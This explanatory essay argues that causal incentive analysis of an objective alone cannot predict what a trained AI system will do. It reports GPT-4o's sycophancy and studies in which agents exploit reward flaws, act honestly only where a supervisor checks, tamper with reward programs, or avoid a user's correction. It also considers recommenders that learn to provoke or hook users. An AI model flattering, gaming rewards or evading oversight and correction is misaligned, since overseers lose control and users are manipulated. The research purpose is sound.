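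Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, while the small number of users who tried the update in A/B tests seemed to like it. The testers' impressions were the only reason OpenAI had to hold the update back, and it released the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

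Training and selection both favoured pleasing users here. OpenAI included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in the new reward, and it also uses them in A/B tests, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would therefore tend to do well in the test meant to check it. The A/B test acted as an outer loop of selection between two candidates, and the more flattering one won.

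The episode can't show how much the learning algorithm contributed. The new reward signal changed the objective, and OpenAI changed the data and other parts of the system at the same time. It hasn't published a comparison with a model trained on the same signals by a different method. There is also no evidence that the A/B test made the model more sycophantic, since a single test can only select between existing versions.

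OpenAI wrote in its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. As with clickbait, this could help if people tire of flattery or regret the advice they took, but it could also reward making people depend on the chatbot, if dependent users report that they are satisfied. OpenAI also committed to blocking releases over problems such as deception, even when A/B tests show that users like the new version.

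## What an incentive analysis of the objective alone can predict

Anyone who knew that OpenAI had added thumbs-up ratings to GPT-4o's reward could have guessed that flattery might increase that reward, but they couldn't have known whether the model would learn to flatter. That also depended on the other rewards, the training method and the tests used to choose which version to release. Causal influence diagrams make such guesses more rigorous, but finding an incentive in a diagram isn't enough to predict what the trained system will do.

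### What the theorems establish

The 2021 theorem by Everitt and colleagues ties an instrumental control incentive to a directed path in a diagram, such as the one from the posts through the user's opinion to clicks. If the path is missing, either the posts can't change the opinion or the opinion can't change the clicks, so no policy, good or bad, can gain clicks by changing the opinion. If the path exists, the theorem shows only that some choice of numbers for the diagram would create the incentive, and real users may not match those numbers. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) therefore conclude in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that a diagram can rule out an instrumental goal but can never establish one.

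False alarms of this kind may be rare. Everitt and colleagues (2019) cite a theorem that connected variables in a causal graph are dependent under almost every choice of probabilities, and they expect someone could adapt it to incentives. Even when the incentive exists, it could be too small to matter.

A system can also have a control incentive on a variable that its best policy leaves unchanged. Suppose (the figures are invented) that news gets 5 clicks from a reader who trusts the app and 3 from one who doesn't, while clickbait gets 4 and destroys that trust. The best policy is to show news, which gets 5 clicks and leaves the trust intact. The same news would have got 3 clicks if clickbait had destroyed the reader's trust. Because 5 and 3 differ, the system has a control incentive on the reader's trust under the definition.

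The definition of the incentive refers only to optimal policies. Everitt and colleagues wrote in 2019 that perfect rationality is almost always an unrealistic assumption, but defended it as the limit that increasingly intelligent systems approach. That defence works only if more capable learners get closer to the best policy for the score in the diagram. A myopic recommender with a larger network gets closer to the best policy for the next click, which may be a poor policy for the month's total.

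### The argument by premises

The case against analysing only the objective has three premises:

1. A system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour would raise its performance on the objective.
2. Training instils a behaviour only if an update or a selection step credits it.
3. Learners with the same objective credit different consequences of their actions.

If all three are true, we can't tell from an incentive alone whether the trained system will pursue it. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), which proposes a way to build incentives into personal AI assistants, calls the analysis by Everitt and colleagues descriptive and says that an incentive affects behaviour only if it enters the agent's decision problem.

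Krueger and colleagues define an incentive by whether a behavior would raise performance, which requires a baseline. Suppose a mediocre recommender earns 3 clicks per visit. Provoking its users would bring that to 4, while matching articles to their interests, which works only if they stay calm, would bring it to 5. Provocation therefore raises performance relative to the current system but lowers it relative to the best policy. A learner that improves in small steps might learn to provoke people and get stuck there, which an analyst who considered only optimal policies would not have predicted.

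The premise that training produces only behaviour that an update credited is false as it stands. Suppose a myopic recommender shows a celebrity story because people click on it, and the story also gives some readers a lasting taste for gossip. The update credits the story for the click, and the change in taste is a side effect.

Behaviour can also come from generalisation. Farquhar and colleagues warn that MONA removes the incentive for multi-step reward hacking but doesn't guarantee that the model won't do it. If developers have given a model a certain "character", it may pursue such plans even though its reinforcement learning never encouraged them. They also point out that language models trained to predict one word at a time write coherent paragraphs, so training on single steps doesn't limit a model to behaviour that makes sense one step at a time. Their warning isn't an experimental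 result, but the language models that were sycophantic before anyone trained them on approval are a real example of behaviour that had not been rewarded. A sufficiently capable model might also work out strategies that its training never rewarded.

These examples are still consistent with a weaker premise, that training favours a behaviour *because of* one of its effects only if an update or a selection step gives the behaviour credit for that effect. The celebrity story spread because of its clicks, and would have spread just as far if it had not changed readers' tastes.

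The examples don't support analysing the objective alone, because if behaviour can arise without any credit, the objective is even less useful for predicting it. They are a bigger problem for replacing the objective with a complete list of what the learner credits, since even a perfect list would omit side effects and inherited habits.

There is good evidence, at least in toy settings, that learners differ in which consequences they credit. Adding a selection step made agents give up immediate reward in the prisoner's dilemma test, and learners with identical rewards differed in whether they drank the whisky. People who object to this premise usually accept those results but deny that the learners had the same objective.

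### Effective objectives

On this view, a myopic recommender's objective is to maximise the next click, while a recommender with a discount factor of 0.99 aims to maximise a long discounted sum of clicks. A selection step that compares recommenders at the end of each week adds another objective. If every learner has its own "effective objective", that objective explains its behaviour after all.

Langlois and Everitt conclude that the specific objective each algorithm is meant to satisfy in the limit determined how their agents behaved. This objective includes criteria such as Bellman optimality, not only the rewards. Krueger and colleagues, by contrast, write that the performance metric specifies the ends, while the choice of algorithm helps specify the means.

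Much of this disagreement is about wording. Both papers hold that two systems with the same rewards can behave differently because of how they learn. If an engineer lowers γ from 0.99 to 0, one side can say she changed the effective objective and the other can say she changed the learner, but both will make the same prediction about the recommender.

A given learner may not have an effective objective. Empirical Sarsa updates its estimates using the actions that the environment executes. Langlois and Everitt say that its full criterion can't be drawn as a diagram with one decision, because it isn't a well-defined optimisation problem. In some environments no policy satisfies it. Myopic Q-learning mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs of the prisoner's dilemma test and learned to defect in the others. The rewards and the code were the same in every run, so no single effective objective fits all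 30 unless it includes the random seed.

An effective objective is also useful only if someone can state it before training. Any trained policy maximises some score, such as one that gives a point for each action the policy takes and nothing for any other action. Because such a score can be constructed for every possible policy, it doesn't help predict which one training will produce.

Langlois and Everitt avoid this problem by deriving each criterion from the update rule. They tested their predictions in an environment where an agent can do a task in reality or in a simulation. Doing the task properly earns 2 in reality and 0 in the simulation, while exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 3 in reality and 1 in the simulation. If the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the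 agent gets −3. In 10% of episodes, the environment sends the agent to the option it didn't choose.

Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa chose reality and tried to exploit the flaw, so the supervisor caught them every time. Empirical Sarsa chose the simulation, where nobody intervenes, and exploited the flaw there. The evolution strategy behaved properly in the simulation and exploited the flaw in reality. Each learner ended with the same policy in all 100 of its runs. Given the rewards, the average return per episode should be about −2.6 for Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa, 0.6 for Empirical Sarsa and 2.7 for the evolution strategy.

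The results match the diagrams that Langlois and Everitt drew for each criterion. The diagram for Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa has no path that would reward them for avoiding the supervisor. A partial diagram for Empirical Sarsa has a path through later states, which rewards the algorithm for moving to places with less supervision. Only the diagram for reward maximisation, which describes the evolution strategy, also has a path through the policy's own structure, which rewards the strategy for looking honest to the supervisor. The supervisor is a fixed rule and not a person, but the behaviour is a simple form of deception, and no one could have predicted from the reward function alone which learners would adopt it.

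Effective objectives describe what training would produce in the limit, but companies stop training well before that. The effective objective of a Q-learner with a high discount factor gives full credit to a five-step strategy for influencing users, but the learner may never try those five steps during training.

The wording could also matter to a regulator. If a law required platforms to disclose their "objective", a company could reasonably hand over the formula that weights replies and likes. To work out the effective objective, the regulator would also need the discount factor, the source of the training data, the retraining schedule and the rule for choosing between versions. The usage that Krueger and colleagues prefer helps in practice because it doesn't suggest that the formula is complete.

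### Diagrams drawn for a particular learner

Defenders of incentive analysis can reply that they always meant it to cover more than the objective. Everitt and colleagues noted that the training method can change the diagram, and in 2019 they recommended their approach for identifying algorithms with problematic incentives.

Their own example is a system that answers questions about the future. Its forecasts can be self-fulfilling, as in the bank example, so the diagram has a path from the answer through the state of the world to the reward. They analyse a remedy by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, called a counterfactual oracle, which tosses a biased coin for every question. On heads, people read the answer and the system gets a reward of 0 regardless of accuracy. On tails, nobody reads the answer and the system gets a reward for accuracy. The heads diagram has no arrow into the reward, and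 the tails diagram has none from the answer to the world, so neither contains the whole path. The remedy changes which answers are scored but keeps the same standard of accuracy.

Farquhar and colleagues apply the 2021 criterion to two ways of training the same kind of agent. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent choosing an action has a control incentive on the current and all later states and rewards. Under MONA, it has one only on the current state, the current reward and the overseer's approval. The MONA agent could still gain by misleading the overseer about whether an action is wise, but not by preparing a trick that would bring reward several steps later.

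Everitt and colleagues give an example in their work on reward tampering, which means interfering with the process that produces the reward. In a small grid world, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the program that calculates the reward initially rewards rocks. If the agent walks past a human user, the user corrects the program. The agent can also change the program directly by stepping on certain tiles. An ordinary reinforcement learner with an optimal policy sets the program to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects them all.

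One proposed solution is for the agent to judge all future events by the reward function it has now. It would then gain nothing by making a future reward function more generous. But if the user corrects the reward function, the agent will start to pursue a different goal and may undo its earlier work. Everitt and colleagues distinguish two ways to handle this:

- A "TI-considering" agent (TI stands for time inconsistency) takes into account that its later actions will follow the new reward function. It wants rocks now and can foresee that a corrected version of itself would not, so it avoids the user and gathers rocks.
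- A "TI-ignoring" agent plans as if all its later actions would follow its present reward function. It has no reason to avoid the user, so it gets corrected and gathers diamonds.

In the diagram for the TI-considering agent, a path leads from the agent's action through the next reward function to its next action, and from there to reward as measured by its present reward function. The diagram for the TI-ignoring agent has no such path. Both agents judge the future by their present reward function, which Everitt and colleagues classify as a change to the utility function. They classify the difference between the two agents as one of "outcome principle", meaning what the agent assumes will happen after it acts. Their framework therefore contains two agents with the same utility function and different incentives. They suggest that some versions of Sarsa may naturally be TI-considering and that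 Q-learning may naturally be TI-ignoring.

The same distinction could matter for a recommender, since a user's opinions help determine its reward. Bob currently scores exposure to conspiracy theories at −100. Suppose a recommender judges all future posts by Bob's present opinions, and a friend is about to send him a video that would convert him into a believer. A TI-considering recommender can foresee that it will later show the converted Bob conspiracy theories, which his present opinions score at −100, so it gains by hiding the friend's message. A TI-ignoring recommender assumes it will keep serving Bob's present tastes, so it gains nothing by hiding the message.

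Burying the message would protect Bob's opinions, but it would also influence him, perhaps in a way he would resent. The proofs also don't carry over fully to people. They assume that the reward function is "private", meaning it doesn't directly affect the rest of the world, whereas Bob's opinions affect what he says, what he buys and whom he talks to.

These examples are good evidence that causal diagrams can represent learning algorithms. But to draw the right diagram, the analyst has to study the learner's update rule, data and selection steps to find out which consequences it credits. The diagram then helps to organise that knowledge and draw conclusions from it.

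### Testing whether a system adapts

An analyst who isn't sure which diagram to draw could find out by experiment. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. The paper uses this definition to work out from experiments which parts of a system make decisions and what those decisions optimise.

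In Kenton and colleagues' main example, a mouse on slippery ice chooses to go left or right. It ends up on the chosen side 75% of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so the mouse gets the cheese with probability 0.70 if it chooses right and 0.30 if it chooses left. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse has time to learn this, the mouse changes its choice. Kenton and colleagues therefore add a node for the mouse's decision rule and one for the rule that places the cheese, with an arrow from the placement rule to the decision rule. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe wouldn't adapt if the pipe became wider, so it isn't an agent.

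Whether a trained system counts as an agent depends on where the analyst draws its boundary. A thermostat alone does not count, because it would keep switching the heater on in a cold room even if someone rewired the heater to cool. The thermostat together with its designers does count, because designers who knew about the change would have built it differently. Kenton and colleagues similarly count the reinforcement learning process as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces.

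Two careful analysts could disagree about the same recommender if they include different parts of its training process. Suppose a company trains several recommenders with myopic updates and regularly copies the most successful one. The effect of recommendations on who uses the app next week doesn't influence the myopic updates, but it does influence which recommender gets copied. An analyst who examines only the updates would conclude that the system isn't trying to shape its audience, while one who includes the selection step might conclude the opposite.

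A simulation could test this by training the recommender twice, once with readers it can influence and once with readers it can't. Kasirzadeh and Evans define "exploits" by a comparison of this kind. But a myopic recommender could fail such a test even if its training gives actions no credit for influencing readers. Readers it can't influence will develop different tastes, so the recommender learns from different clicks and may end up with a different policy.

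A fairer version would let the readers change in both cases. In the second case, they would change as they did in an earlier run of the same training, regardless of what the recommender showed them. A myopic learner would face the same mixture of tastes in both cases and should settle on roughly the same policy. A learner that takes its influence on readers into account would find that it no longer had any, and should stop giving up reward to influence them. Researchers would have to compare averages over many runs, since training can settle on different policies by chance.

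### One recommender, trained in three ways

Suppose a news app shows each user 30 articles a day, and the company wants to maximize long-run clicks. It could train the recommender with myopic updates, with myopic updates plus a weekly selection step, or with reinforcement learning using γ = 0.99 per article, which gives an effective horizon of about 100 articles.

| Training | What the step observes | Over what time | What it credits |
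|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic updates | The user's record, the article and whether the user clicked | One article | That article, for that click |
| Weekly selection on retention | The share of each version's users who are still active | Seven days, or 210 articles per user | The winning version as a whole |
| Reinforcement learning, γ = 0.99 | The user's record, the article, the click and the updated record | Mostly the next 100 articles, or just over three days | Each article, for its own click and for later clicks that it made more likely |

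The weekly selection uses retention instead of clicks, so it changes the objective as well as the learner. To change only the learner, the company could compare versions by the total clicks of everyone who started the week with each one, counting people who left as zero.

Now consider three habits that a recommender might acquire. The numbers are again invented:

- **Gossip:** A celebrity headline earns 0.1 more clicks than the alternative and slowly gives readers a taste for gossip.
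- **Provocation:** An article that angers the reader loses 0.3 clicks at once, then adds 0.01 expected clicks to each of the next 100 articles.
- **Compulsion:** An article that starts to make the reader check the app compulsively loses 0.3 clicks at once and has no further effect for five days. From then on it adds 0.01 expected clicks per article, partly because 82% of users are still active at the end of the week instead of 80%.

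All three could raise total clicks over the long run. In a diagram with total clicks as the utility, each works through a path from the articles to the reader's state of mind to clicks, so an analysis of the objective would flag all three.

Myopic updates favour only the habit of showing gossip, because only that habit gains clicks immediately. They don't credit the change in taste, although later updates will make the system show more gossip to readers who have come to like it.

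The reinforcement learner can also learn to provoke people, because at γ = 0.99 the later clicks are worth about 0.63 now, more than the 0.3 lost. But it has no incentive to create compulsive users, because that effect begins only after 150 articles, so discounting reduces the value of all the later clicks to about 0.22. A click one week away has a weight of 0.12.

The weekly selection can reward compulsion, even though the reinforcement learner does not, despite its seemingly long horizon. If each version has 10,000 users, the difference between 80% and 82% of them staying is about 3.6 standard errors, so the company would usually pick the version whose users had formed the habit. The company wouldn't need to know that the habit existed or which articles had caused it. Provocation would not affect the selection unless anger also changed how many people stayed.

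But selection can only spread the habit if at least one version already has it, and the myopic updates between selections tend to weaken it because it loses clicks in the short run. In the prisoner's dilemma test, selection was more likely to overcome such updates when it happened often. A weekly selection step might therefore be too infrequent to offset the thousands of updates in between. The habit would be more likely to survive in a part of the system that the updates don't change, such as the timing of notifications.

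Drawing a separate diagram for each learner would capture some of these differences. For the myopic updates, the utility node is the next click, so tastes that affect only later clicks are no longer on a path to it. If an article changes the reader before they decide whether to click on it, that change is still on a path to the next click. For the weekly selection, the decision is which version to keep and the utility is retention. The 2021 framework allows this, since Everitt and colleagues note that a single decision can represent the choice of a whole policy.

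But the graph is the same for every discount factor above 0. At γ = 0.1, provocation would lose 0.3 clicks and gain only about 0.001 later, so no sensible learner would adopt it. An analyst can use the graph's paths to tell a myopic learner from a non-myopic one, but needs the numerical values to tell γ = 0.1 from γ = 0.99.

### How the analysis can go wrong

If the company uses only myopic updates, the objective still rewards provoking users, but the recommender doesn't learn to do it. A warning based on the objective might therefore lead the company to abandon a recommender that would never have provoked anyone. The warning is still useful, because a later switch to reinforcement learning would reveal the incentive. Krueger and colleagues observe that much of the work on incentives tries to remove the bad ones, while in practice developers often only hide them from the learning algorithm.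 An analysis of the objective can't show whether, or how well, an incentive is hidden, so it is a poor guide to how urgent the problem is.

An analyst who reads the update code, finds a discount factor of 0 and draws a diagram with only the next click will correctly conclude that the updates don't reward compulsion. But if the company also selects models for retention every week, that outer loop means the system as a whole does reward it. Missing this incentive is more dangerous than raising a false alarm because it gives the company a reason to stop looking.

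The score itself can also depend on longer-term results. Farquhar and colleagues found that multi-step reward hacking can occur under myopic training when the overseer's approval depends on observed outcomes. They therefore require the overseer to judge an action by its expected consequences, without seeing the actual outcome. Retraining the recommender on session length breaks this rule, even when γ is 0.

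A system can influence people without having an incentive to do so. The 2021 definition of an instrumental control incentive deliberately excludes side effects. If users' moods had no effect on the score, there would be no incentive to control them, even if every optimal policy changed them in the same way. Selection can also spread side effects. Suppose one version of the app keeps more users because its sports coverage is better, and it also happens to choose headlines that make people anxious. If the anxiety has no effect on retention, it isn't rewarded, but those headlines still reach every user when that version replaces the others.

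Krueger and colleagues mention a medical case in which a system's influence on people could lower its accuracy. A model trained on hospital records predicted a lower risk from pneumonia for asthma patients, whose risk was lower because doctors had been treating them more aggressively. If doctors relied on this prediction and treated these patients less aggressively, the change would harm the patients and make the model's predictions less accurate. A diagram of what the model gains by influencing doctors would not show this. The hospital would have to look at what happens to patients when doctors use the model.
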